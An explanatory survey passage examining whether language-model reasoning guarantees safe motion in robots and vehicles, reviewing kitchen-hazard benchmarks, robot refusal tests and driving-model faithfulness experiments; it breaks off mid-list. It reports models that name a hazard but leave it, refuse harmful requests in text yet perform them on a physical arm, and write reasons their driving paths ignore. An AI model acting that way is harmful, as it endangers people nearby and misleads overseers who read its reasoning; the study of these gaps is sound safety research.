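# Does safe reasoning by language models guarantee safe physical behaviour in groups of robots and vehicles?

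## How a language model controls a machine, and what a safety guarantee would mean

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers a written prompt with more text. In the 2020s engineers began connecting such models to machines that move: robot arms, service robots, drones and cars. The model reads a description of the machine's situation and produces an instruction or a number, which other software turns into motion. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the latest of four stages. In the first, industrial arms of the 1980s followed handwritten rules. In the second, learned components took over perception, and in the third, whole systems learned to map sensor readings directly to actions. Language models add the ability to take an order in ordinary words and plan a long task around it.

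Many of these models write out their reasoning before each action, and the reasoning often sounds careful, mentioning the distance to the car ahead or the person standing near the table. Whether that text is evidence that the machine will move safely depends on what happens between the text and the motors, and on what "safely" means.

### One command, from instruction to motion

The term LLM agent covers a language model that repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses an action for one machine. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated 22 cars on a circular road 230 m long, each with its own LLM agent, and logged every decision. The standing instruction was to drive steadily at about 30 km/h and never hit the car in front. Ten seconds into one run, car 3 went through this cycle:

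1. The agent received the car's speed (8.3 m/s), the gap to the car ahead (5.01 m), the rate at which that gap was closing (0.30 m/s) and a five-second history of the same values.
2. The model, GLM-4-Flash, wrote its stated reasoning, also known as its chain of thought. The conclusion was to speed up slightly to reach the target speed while keeping a safe gap.
3. With the reasoning came a command: raise the target speed by 0.5 m/s.
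4. Software divided that change by the length of the decision cycle, 0.5 s, which gives a requested acceleration of 1 m/s².
5. A safety layer compared the request with the current speed and gap, overrode it if the car was too close, and capped both the acceleration and how abruptly it could change.
6. The simulator moved the car in steps of 0.1 s, five to a decision. The new positions became the next observation for car 3 and for the car behind it.

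The reasoning layer is the part of the system that interprets, plans and judges safety in language (steps 1 to 3). The dynamics layer is the part that turns a command into forces and motion, and it includes any limits enforced there.

The model's reasoning in this cycle does not quite match its command. At 8.3 m/s the car was already travelling at about 30 km/h, so another 0.5 m/s would take it past the target stated in the reasoning. At the same moment, Car 1, with a gap of 5.47 m, received a command to slow down by 0.1 m/s. Even here, the model did not control the motion alone. Qi and Guan's abstract presents the safety layer as a clamp against collisions, but their methods section also lists a controller that works during normal driving.

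### Slow decisions over a fast loop

At 8.3 m/s a car covers about 4.2 m in one half-second decision cycle, and the cars on the ring started with gaps of about 6 m. With a controller that made 200 corrections a second, the same car would move about 4 cm between corrections. This difference in pace shapes nearly every design. Helix, a robot control system that *Leap-VLA* (2026) uses as a comparison, runs its vision-and-language model at 7 to 9 cycles a second and a much smaller motion network at 200. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes the typical language model as slower still, revising its output every few seconds or minutes above a control loop that works in milliseconds.

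The half-second cycle on the ring road was half a second of simulated time. Qi and Guan estimate that 300 simulated seconds took 10 to 15 hours to compute, or 60 to 90 seconds for each cycle, with all 22 cars sharing a connection that handled three requests at once. A car with its own processor should need much less time, but the result does not show whether the model could have kept up on a real road.

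Because a language model is slow, its command is based on the state of the world when it began computing, which may have changed by the time the command arrives. Better reasoning does not remove this safety problem. Du and Chan therefore treat the computing time as a delay in the control loop. They treat a failed call to the model as a lost message, after which the controller keeps using the last value it received.

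### Where the model can sit

During operation, a language model is furthest from the motors when it only chooses tasks. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which a high-level model issues an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and a low-level model turns camera images and that instruction into movements. The instruction stays in force until some condition ends it. The low-level model is often a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes images and text and outputs motion. Because that network also responds to images of the scene, its movements may not follow the plan, so a sound plan does not guarantee sound movement. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) studied a planner that outputs waypoints (a target arm position, a gripper state and a duration) and a separate network that carries them out while also using the planner's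 images and instruction, and found that the two were misaligned.

A language model can also act closer to the machine, by setting the parameters of a conventional controller. *LanguageMPC*, a driving system from 2023, pairs a language model with model predictive control, in which a program repeatedly computes the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, carries out the first and computes again. The language model picks the weights that define "best", which set how much staying on the planned path, gentle commands, smoothness and safety each count. Raising the safety weight can make the car stop and wait, but safety is still only a preference, which the other terms can outweigh if they are large enough. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) adds a fixed valid range for each parameter the model may change. This rules out absurd values,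 but a combination of valid values can still make the car drive badly.

In the third placement, the model sets speed or trajectory directly, as on the ring road. Qi and Guan contrast their design with CoMAL, an earlier system by Yao and colleagues. In CoMAL, the language model revises a car-following controller's target speed, maximum acceleration and minimum gap once a second, and the controller computes the acceleration every 0.1 s. The controller smooths out variation in the model's answers. Much more of that variation affects the car's motion when the model sets the speed itself. Qi and Guan therefore expect the CoMAL arrangement to be less vulnerable, but they have not tested the two against each other.

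Du and Chan also find that, across the literature, guarantees weaken as designs couple the language model more tightly to the fast loop. They place the strongest guarantees with systems in which the model only writes control code in advance and conventional tools verify the code before use. Among the weakest is RT-2, a vision-language-action model that outputs robot actions and has essentially no formal guarantee. This is a pattern in existing designs, not a theorem, and an independent limit on motion can change the strength of the guarantee for any of them.

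### Three properties that go by the name of safety

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This definition is reasonable, but nobody can test a machine against it. An assessor needs a narrower one, and there are at least three candidates.

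One possible safety guarantee is that the machine never collides. Control engineers express this with a safe set, the states in which the machine must stay. For a car, the safe set could be every state with h ≥ 0, where h = gap − 2.5 m. The guarantee holds if a car that starts in the set never leaves it. Control barrier functions, a mathematical tool for limiting commands so that the machine stays in the safe set, belong to the dynamics layer.

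Another is that the machine deals with the hazards in its task. Many of these are semantic hazards, which depend on what things are or mean, such as metal in a microwave, and cannot be detected by measuring distance. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if a resident needs it and disturb nobody at rest. Before the robot moves, a checker can catch a plan that enters a room during rest hours. Only current sensor data can show that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only the control loop can react to a resident who steps into the corridor. Even if the model's reasoning was faultless when written, it could not have included the room's closure or the resident's movement.

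The remaining property, collective stability, belongs to the group. A group is stable if small disturbances die out as they pass from one machine to the next. Under collective instability, they grow even though no machine makes a gross error. This can happen without a language model. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, drove seven 2018 car models behind a lead car, fitted a mathematical model to each, and concluded that all seven would amplify disturbances along a line of traffic. They tested one of the seven directly, using a lead car and seven identical followers. A slowdown of 6 mph grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's cruise control switched itself off.

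A hypothetical example shows how distinct the three properties are. Thirteen delivery carts follow a lead cart down a hospital corridor at 1 m/s. Each has good brakes and never comes within half a metre of anything, but when the cart ahead slows, it slows by 1.2 times as much. If the lead cart slows by 0.1 m/s, the fifth follower slows by 0.25 m/s, the tenth by 0.62 m/s, and the thirteenth stops, blocking the corridor without a collision. Meanwhile, one cart has parked an oxygen cylinder against a hot radiator, also without a collision. Better reasoning about cylinders would not prevent the traffic jam, and the gentler braking needed to prevent it might well leave a cart too close to a nurse who steps out of a doorway.

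Researchers have also argued, about language models in general, that the safety of each model does not guarantee the safety of a group. Anwar and colleagues include "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety" among their 18 challenges, and *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that individually well-aligned models can still fail together.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

In the strictest sense, a guarantee is a proof that the machine cannot leave the safe set, given certain assumptions. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of learning methods for robot control, stress that such guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure of the stated problem. Typical assumptions are that the equations of motion are right and that disturbances stay below some size. If the road is icier than the equations allow, a car can slide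 out of the safe set even though the proof is valid. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a practical condition, that the optimisation problem used to pick the safe command must have a solution whenever the machine needs one.

Du and Chan outline what a stability proof would require for a system that includes a language model. The controller has to keep the machine's state bounded under any bounded disturbance, and the error in the model's output has to have a known bound, at least with known probability. The machine's deviation then has a bound too. They offer this as a template for designers, and they name the lack of actual stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Bounding the model's error looks like the harder condition to meet, since there is no natural limit on how wrong a language model's answer can be. Fixed valid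 ranges set a crude limit, which may be part of why parameter-setting is easier to certify than direct control.

A weaker guarantee is that the machine stays in the safe set with probability at least p. Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" in this sense throughout. Its strength depends on whether p applies to each decision or to a whole run. If each decision is safe with probability 99.99%, a five-minute run on the ring road, with 13,200 decisions, would still include an average of 1.3 unsafe ones. Estimating p is also difficult because each step of an LLM agent depends on the steps before it, so the usual formulas for independent samples do not apply. Bensalem and colleagues note that anyone who replaces the underlying model has to estimate the probabilities again.

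Often, though, "guaranteed safe" means only that the system has done well in tests. Good test results are evidence of safety, and we can roughly estimate how strong that evidence is. If 300 independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided that later use resembles the trials. For language models, the strength of the evidence depends mostly on whether that condition holds. Bensalem and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot establish safety for LLM agents, because nobody can list in advance all the ways they might fail.

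### Writing a rule so that a program can check it

All three kinds of guarantee need a rule precise enough to be true or false of a given run. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation that adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logical statements. The rule for the ring road might be:

always (gap > 2.5 m)

A program can check this rule against a recording or live data. With signal temporal logic, the version for measured quantities, it can also compute a margin. A run whose smallest gap was 2.8 m satisfied the rule by 0.3 m, while one whose smallest gap was 2.1 m broke it by 0.4 m. Qi and Guan use the 2.5 m threshold to count dangerous approaches after the fact. A safety filter, a component that changes a command just enough to keep the machine in the safe set, would have to enforce that threshold.

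The notation does not help choose the right rule. Cars whose gaps swing between 3 m and 15 m satisfy the rule above even though the traffic stops and starts, so collective stability needs a separate rule that compares disturbances at the front and back of the line. The rule "never (metal inside and microwave running)" is just as short, but applying it requires a component that reliably detects metal inside the microwave.

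With the terms fixed, whether safe reasoning guarantees safe behaviour comes down to three questions:

- Does the stated reasoning govern the action, or can a model describe a hazard correctly and then move as if it had not?
- If each agent's reasoning is sound, can the group still fail? On the ring road, agents that regularly reasoned about safety produced stop-and-go waves.
- If reasoning falls short in either way, do hard limits on motion or monitors that watch the system in use make up the difference, and under which assumptions?

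## Testing whether a model that recognises a hazard also acts on it

An assessor can test whether a model's reasoning governs its actions by presenting it with the same hazard twice. The assessor first shows the model a scene and asks what is dangerous in it, then gives it a household task in the same scene and scores what it does. For example, the task might be to wash a butter knife when there is a phone in the sink. If the model points out the phone when asked but runs the tap over it during the task, lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure.

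### The same kitchen as a question and as a task

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran this paired test on eleven models, all released in 2025, in 30 simulated kitchens. The planted hazards fell into six classes: appliance misuse, falls and trips, fire, property damage, food spoilage and unsanitary conditions.

In the question test, the model judges a scene in which another agent is working. It must say there is a hazard and describe the right one, and a second language model checks the description. In the task test, the model names the next action at each step of a pre-recorded run. It gets credit only if it picks the one action that removes the hazard and labels that action's purpose as hazard removal. The recording supplies the correct history at every step, so an early mistake cannot stop the model from reaching the hazard.

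A model might fail the task because it cannot make out the phone in the image. To separate poor perception from poor planning, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues ran both tests with images alone and again with a written description of the visible objects and their states. These are the results with the description, averaged over the six classes:

| Model | Recognised the hazard when asked (%) | Removed it during the task (%) | Alignment rate (%) | Did both (%) |
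|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.8 | 1.5 | 71.0 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.6 | 4.8 | 62.6 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0 | 7.0 | 64.2 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 49.9 | 8.0 | 53.5 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 56.3 | 6.6 | 45.4 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8 | 12.3 | 49.6 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 VL 4B | 31.2 | 9.2 | 72.2 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B | 45.0 | 15.6 | 65.5 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2 | 19.7 | 55.6 | 16 |
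| Gemini 1.5 ER | 77.9 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 59 |

The alignment rate measures how often a model's answer and its action agree. It can mislead because it also counts scenes in which the model failed both tests. This is why Gemma 3 4B, which removed almost no hazards, has a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column counts only the scenes in which the model both recognised and removed the hazard. It is calculated as (Q + E + A − 100) / 2, where Q is the recognition rate, E the removal rate and A the alignment rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both in 58.9% of scenes, and in about a third it recognised the hazard but left it in place. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B removed fewer than one in five of the hazards it recognised. The Gemini 2.5 Pro figures are the least certain because cost limited that model to 100 examples.

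Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that recognising a hazard is a poor indicator of whether a model will act on it, except in the case of fire. When given the description, the two Gemini models turned off an unattended stove in 98% and 100% of cases, which the researchers attribute to how easy a lit stove is to detect and fix. But the exception is narrow, since Qwen 2.5 VL 32B recognised every fire hazard and dealt with only 2.3% of them. With images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognised every fire hazard but dealt with 29.4%.

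The models could plan well enough when there was no hazard. Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of hazard-free steps, compared with 19.7% of hazardous ones. Across models, most wrong actions were steps towards the goal. Both results fit the explanation that pursuing the task leads the models to neglect the hazard.

Nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes without a planted hazard, so some of the recognition may reflect a general tendency to report hazards. The scoring is also strict, giving no credit to a model that planned to rescue the phone one step later. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues regard their figures as a best case because the model works from a recording, where its mistakes do not affect later events. Strict scoring lowers the figures, however, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Neither seems large enough to explain why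 Qwen 2.5 VL 72B had a recognition rate of 64% on appliance misuse but a removal rate of zero.

### The step that goes missing

A mitigation score does not show which part of the planning failed. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for finding out, called SAFEL, and 942 scenarios to run them on, called EmbodyGuard. A little over half of the scenarios are malicious orders, such as cutting a cable that holds up a television. The others are ordinary orders with a hidden hazard, such as toasting a sandwich that is still in a flammable wrapper. In that case, the robot should accept the order and take the wrapper off first. The thirteen models tested date from May 2024 to January 2025.

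SAFEL breaks the response into four parts and tests each one separately:

1. **Refusal.** The model decides whether to accept the order.
2. **Goal interpretation.** The model states what should be true once the robot has carried out the order safely.
3. **Transition modelling.** Given the name of an action, the model states what must be true beforehand and what the action changes.
4. **Action sequencing.** The model writes the whole plan, and a program executes it symbolically and checks every condition along the way.

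All but the smallest model rejected between 83% and 99% of the malicious orders, and every model accepted every ordinary one. On the ordinary orders, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) correctly identified 94% of the relations between objects in the goal, such as what should be on top of what, and 71% of the properties of single objects, but it scored 47% on transition modelling. It produced a safe and complete plan in only 44.75% of scenarios, the best result of any model.

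Missing steps account for 34 of o1's 55.25 percentage points of failure, and steps in the wrong order account for none. In the sandwich example, o1's typical error would be to leave the wrapper on. Missing steps were the most common error for all five of the best planners. A further 12.25 points of o1's failures were errors in the formal notation, which are weak evidence of how well it judges danger. Without them, o1 would have been safe in about half of the scenarios.

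The missing steps do not seem to come from poor transition modelling alone, such as not knowing that a sandwich must be unwrapped before toasting. Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) had the best transition score on these scenarios, at 68%, but planned safely in only 26.25% of them, well behind o1. The transition test also compares each answer with a single reference definition, so it can penalise a reasonable answer that adds a detail. The finding about missing steps is more reliable because it comes from executing the plans.

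### From a safe plan to an unsafe trajectory

A plan with every step in place can still go wrong when the robot carries it out. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, write safety rules in temporal logic and use them for checks at three levels. Their running example is a robot that cooks with an oven, under two rules:

always (oven on → eventually oven off)

always (oven on → paper towel not near oven)

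At the semantic level, the model translates the rules from English into logic, and a program tests whether each formula is equivalent to the correct one. At the plan level, the program checks the model's list of steps against the rules. The example plan includes turning the oven off, so it satisfies the first rule. The program cannot determine whether the plan satisfies the second rule, because "put the towel on the counter" does not specify how far the counter is from the oven.

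Only a trajectory-level test can show whether the model acts on a hazard it recognises. The model expands the plan into detailed actions several times, a simulator executes each version, and the program merges the runs into a tree and searches every branch for a violation. In the worked example, every branch contains a violation. In one branch the towel ends up near the hot oven, and in another the robot breaks a separate rule about holding a knife. The search covers only the branches that the simulator ran, so finding no violations would not prove that the plan is safe.

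Four language models were tested at all three levels: Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 (both August 2025). Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of plans were safe, but only 27% to 54% of trajectories were. For DeepSeek-V3.1, 96.5% of plans and 34.9% of trajectories were safe, and only 15% of trajectories were safe and achieved the task.

These numbers do not measure how often a safe plan led to an unsafe trajectory, because the plans and trajectories come from different tasks. The plans are from 91 long tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, and the trajectories are from 211 short and long tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more detailed physics. The trajectory scores also include errors by the low-level controllers. Even so, a good score for reasoning about rules did not predict a good score for movement. GPT-5 translated the rules least accurately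 of the four models and had the lowest share of safe plans, yet its trajectories were the safest.

Zhan and colleagues trace the drop partly to the raw coordinates that the models pass to the controllers, which can send an arm along an unsafe path, and partly to the controllers themselves, which typically have no safety mechanism that works during a movement. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that reasoning in language leaves out force, friction and timing, and that the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. Giving the model images helped somewhat, as GPT-5's share of safe trajectories was 67.8% with images and 53.6% with text descriptions.

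### Where newer models stand

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released between May 2024 and November 2025. It describes everything in text, so a failure cannot be due to poor vision. In one part, the model judges whether a single action is safe in a given environment, across 1,000 examples. In the other, it plans 243 household tasks in which an average of 12 potential hazards lie among 96 objects. For example, a task may involve an out-of-date potato, a dirty plate and a metal spoon in the microwave. Hazards that the robot leaves behind, such as a burner still on, also count.

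The table covers four of the nine. "With help" means the model received safety guidelines and examples of safe plans, then reviewed its own plan before execution.

| Model | Released | Unsafe single actions recognised (%) | Hazard-free plans, basic prompt (%) | Hazard-free plans, with help (%) | Expected from recognition alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 99.2 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 91 |
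| GPT-5 mini | Aug 2025 | 97.4 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 96.4 | 31.3 | 72.4 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | 91.8 | 28.0 | 50.8 | 36 |

The last column is a rough calculation, not one of Farag and colleagues' results. A plan is hazard-free only if the model avoids every hazard, so small error rates add up. If GPT-5 mini independently catches each of the twelve hazards with probability 0.974, it will catch them all with probability 0.974¹², or about 73%. This benchmark is crude because some potential hazards never arise in a given plan. Still, all the models fall short of it with the basic prompt and come close to or exceed it with help.

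This suggests that much of the gap arises because models don't check for hazards unless prompted. The single-action test includes a general safety reminder, whereas the basic planning prompt was designed to test whether a model would apply its safety knowledge without being told to. If so, better prompting can close much of the gap, but not all of it. With help, the nine models still left an average of 57% of the hazards that came up unmitigated, and Gemini 3 Pro left about 30%.

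Reviewing a plan can also make a robot less useful. When GPT-5 mini reviewed its plans, the share without hazards rose from 61% to 70%, but its task success fell from 80% to 61%. The share of plans that were both safe and successful fell from 53% to 48%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of safe and successful plans, at 78%.

For models released in 2026, the closest evidence concerns harmful requests rather than hidden hazards. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven frontier models such requests, first in text and then while they controlled a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% in simulation, even when told what the objects were. On the physical robot, six models that commanded the gripper's position refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that commanded the joints refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, refused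 every text request but refused in none of its trials on the physical robot. This weakens the one encouraging result from SAFEL, because SAFEL tested refusal in text.

In the robot transcripts, some models missed the hazard, some named the dangerous object without working out what would happen, and some recognised the danger and went ahead. Even the refusals are weak evidence of safe reasoning, because they often depended on uncertainty about what an object was rather than on the harm the action would do.

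*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment with GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), in which the model controlled a real robot arm through a coding tool. It produced the harmful outcome in all five tasks, each tried once. In one, it wiped a bare memory module with a wet tissue because the user had asked it to. Three of the tasks were malicious requests, such as drawing a Nazi flag on a whiteboard, so they test refusal more than awareness of physical danger. Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the problem persists in a newer and more capable model.

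### Two kinds of danger inside the model

A model might refuse to describe a harmful act and then perform it because safety training on text teaches it to respond to dangerous wording, while it represents physical danger differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, looked for such a difference in models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They compared instructions with openly harmful wording, such as "ignite the curtain", with instructions that are harmful only because of physics, such as "microwave an egg".

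The method uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's hidden states. One probe separates safe instructions from those with harmful wording, and another separates safe instructions from physically dangerous ones. Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states. If the model represented both kinds of danger in the same way, the two directions should be no further apart than the directions for two random groups of unsafe instructions.

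In the smallest Qwen2.5 model (September 2024), the angle between the two directions was 76°. When Wang and colleagues randomly split the same 300 unsafe instructions into groups of the same sizes, the angle averaged 60°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°, and never reached 76°. The larger Qwen2.5 models had similar angles, and two other small models from 2024, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2, showed the same pattern. The two signals are therefore separable but not fully independent, which would require an angle nearer 90°.

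Wang and colleagues tried an existing detector, which uses hidden states to identify harmful text, on physically dangerous instructions. It caught only 10% to 19% of them, which matters for anyone who wants to reuse a text filter on a robot. They also built a test in which danger depends on the combination of an object and a place, so no single word is enough to identify it. A probe on the smallest model's hidden states reached a balanced accuracy of 67%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5 models of various sizes scored between 54% and 58% when asked outright whether the instruction was safe. The hidden states contained some information about physical danger that was missing from the verbal answers.

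This could help explain why refusals in text fail to carry over to a robot, though nobody has shown that it is the cause. It explains much less about the kitchen results, where the models described the hazard but did nothing about it. The probe reads only the instruction, before the model has made a plan, and without images or a description of the surroundings. An outside classifier can find the signal, but the model may not use it when choosing an action.

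The separation also appears outside robotics. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compared harmful content with unsafe use of software tools in a Qwen and a Llama model, and found that the models' internal directions for the two risks had almost nothing in common in most layers, so safety training on one kind of risk may not cover another.

### The case for intervening in the reasoning

Despite these results, *SafeMind* (2025) argues that the reasoning chain is the right place to intervene. It argues that unsafe behaviour is most likely to start there, because the robot decides what to do by interpreting the order, understanding the scene and breaking the task into actions, and motion control only carries out the decision.

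The kitchen experiments give some support for this. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues split the work between a safety judge, which looks only for hazards, and a planner that receives the judge's findings. With this split, Qwen 3 VL 32B's removal rate for appliance misuse rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, so the model could evidently plan the removal once the judge had identified the hazard. Its average removal rate across the six hazard classes rose much less, from 19.7% to 32.5%, although the judge recognised 57.2% of the hazards. For fire, where the single model had done well, the rate fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea further with a separate guard model, trained to examine an image and a proposed action and explain any physical risk.

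SafeMindAgent, the system proposed in *SafeMind*, includes checks at every stage. It retrieves written safety knowledge, such as the fact that water short-circuits electronic devices, to guide the plan. It then compares the plan with the scene, and finally checks each action and sends back corrections. With GPT-4o (November 2024 version) as the underlying model, its safety rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.4% for the best of five other agent designs using the same model and 37.2% for GPT-4o on its own. Task success was 93.8%, so the gain did not come from refusing everything.

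SafeMindAgent still handled only 58.1% of inherently dangerous orders safely. For ordinary orders in a dangerous scene, such as turning on a microwave with a cat inside, the safety rate was 72.8%, and the agent both avoided the hazard and finished the job in 59.8% of cases. It did best, at 92.5%, when the order spelled out the safety requirement. Its knowledge base came from 300 tasks in the same benchmark that supplied the test, so its knowledge matched the test better than it could be expected to match a real home. *SafeMind* suggests that a sufficiently comprehensive knowledge base could bring the rates close to perfect, which is optimistic given that advantage.

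The evaluation also tested only written action sequences, which a GPT-4 judge compared with the expected ones for scenes made by an image generator. No simulator or robot carried out the actions, so the score would not have reflected the towel ending up too close to the oven.

*SafeMind*'s argument holds for semantic hazards, because the decision to take the wrapper off the sandwich has to come from something that interprets the scene. It fails where the danger arises after the decision, as it did in many of Zhan and colleagues' trajectories. Better reasoning can make a missing step less likely, but it cannot make up for a controller that follows a bad coordinate without checking it.

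## Testing whether a vehicle's stated reasoning determines its motion

The kitchen tests compared what a model recognised in one run with what it did in another. Driving models allow a closer test, because many of them write a reason and plan a path in the same run. A car can slow down after its model writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian, even if the written reason did not cause the braking. An engineer can use the reasons to understand the car's motion after a crash, or a monitor can use them to check it live, only if the reasons and the motion are connected.

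### How one model produces a sentence and a path

Most of the experiments use Alpamayo, a family of driving vision-language-action models from the chip maker NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design. A backbone network takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes an instruction, and writes a sentence that links a driving decision to its cause, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking. A separate network, the action generator, then refines random numbers into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Equations of motion turn these pairs into a path for the next 6.4 s.

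*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer of the action generator draws on the backbone's stored calculations for the whole input, including the images, the motion history and the generated text. The images can therefore affect the vehicle's path either through this text or directly. If the direct route dominates, the text may be accurate but have no effect on the driving.

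Kim and colleagues also found that writing the sentence and predicting the path rely on partly different parts of Alpamayo 1.5's backbone. They ranked the parts by their estimated importance to each task. The two rankings largely agreed in the earlier layers and diverged in the later ones. Removing the parts least important to the sentence left it intact but made the path worse, while removing those least important to the path corrupted the sentence.

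In a fully faithful model, the scene would affect the path only through the text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write this as a chain:

scene → description → justification → decision → path

By this definition, each item depends only on the one before it. This can be tested by overwriting the decision "keep lane" with "turn right". The car must then turn right, whatever the cameras show. Such a model would be easy to audit, but unsafe text would lead to unsafe driving.

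### Comparing the path with the text

The weakest test checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre described in the text. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of sentences and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, using a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. In 50 pairs the sentence was unreliable, usually because it misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. In 26 of the other 100, the path did not follow the sentence. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so 26 in 100 is not the failure rate for ordinary driving.

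Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for the same model in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, which checked only left and right. In the 155 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning specified left or right, its path ended on that side 71 times, slightly worse than chance. AutoVLA, which outputs its reasoning and actions as one sequence without a separate action generator, ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset.

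The Alpamayo figure probably understates how well the car's motion matches its stated reasoning. Manalu and colleagues judged whether the car moved left or right by where its path ended, but on a bend the endpoint depends mostly on the road. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, the stated reasoning was to nudge left, but the path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved left as stated, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it.

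A good match between stated reasoning and motion can also mislead. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and actual changes of speed in CARLA, a driving simulator. For ORION, a model that answers three questions about the scene before it plans a path, the match was between 74% and 100%, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. For Alpamayo 1.5, it fell to 13% at 10 to 20 m from a stopped car. Much of this mismatch was due to timing, because Alpamayo braked early and was crawling well before it reached the obstacle, while its stated reasoning was still to slow down.

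ORION's reasoning is more trustworthy by this test. But the text and the path can match without either influencing the other, because both may respond to the same thing, such as a red light. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Changing what the model sees

A stronger test changes the model's input and compares how the text and the path respond. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of corruption: darkness, glare, two levels of fog and four levels of noise. The path moved by 4.1 m on average when the stated reasoning stayed the same word for word, and by 21.8 m, or 5.3 times as far, when at least one word changed.

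Each distance is the square root of the summed squared displacements at all 64 points of the path, so it does not measure how far the car would stray. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical displacement per point of about 0.5 m when the sentence stayed the same and 2.7 m when it changed, and leaves the ratio at 5.3.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj changed the images, not the text, so their result does not show that the new sentence changed the car's motion. A badly corrupted image could disturb both the sentence and the motion. The two were also only weakly linked in some cases. Darkness, for example, changed 39% of the sentences but added only 5 cm to the average error relative to the recorded drive. The result does support their proposal to treat a change in the text as a warning sign.

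In a separate comparison, Priyadershi and Frtunikj cut the model off after one token (a word or part of a word) to stop it writing its reasoning. Its error averaged 11.8% lower with reasoning than without. This is closer to causal evidence, but the cut-off also reduces how much the model computes, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

Changing a model's input can also make its path contradict its text. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) added a small sideways offset to the written information that a driving model receives. The model still correctly described accelerating with a minor steering change, but its path became very unsafe. In a similar test at a red light, the model correctly wrote that the light was red and the car needed to wait, but its path had the car moving. The model had apparently learned to plan from the written information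 as a shortcut.

Manalu and colleagues edited the images instead. They erased the object that the model had given as its reason from every camera view and ran the model again, in 425 cases across three models. The new text never treated the erased object as present, so the reasoning does respond to the scene. But the path did not always change to match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this failure but do not report how often it happens.

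### Replacing the text and keeping the images

The strongest of the three tests changes only the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. For Alpamayo it works like this:

1. They choose an empty road with a green light, so nothing in the images calls for braking.
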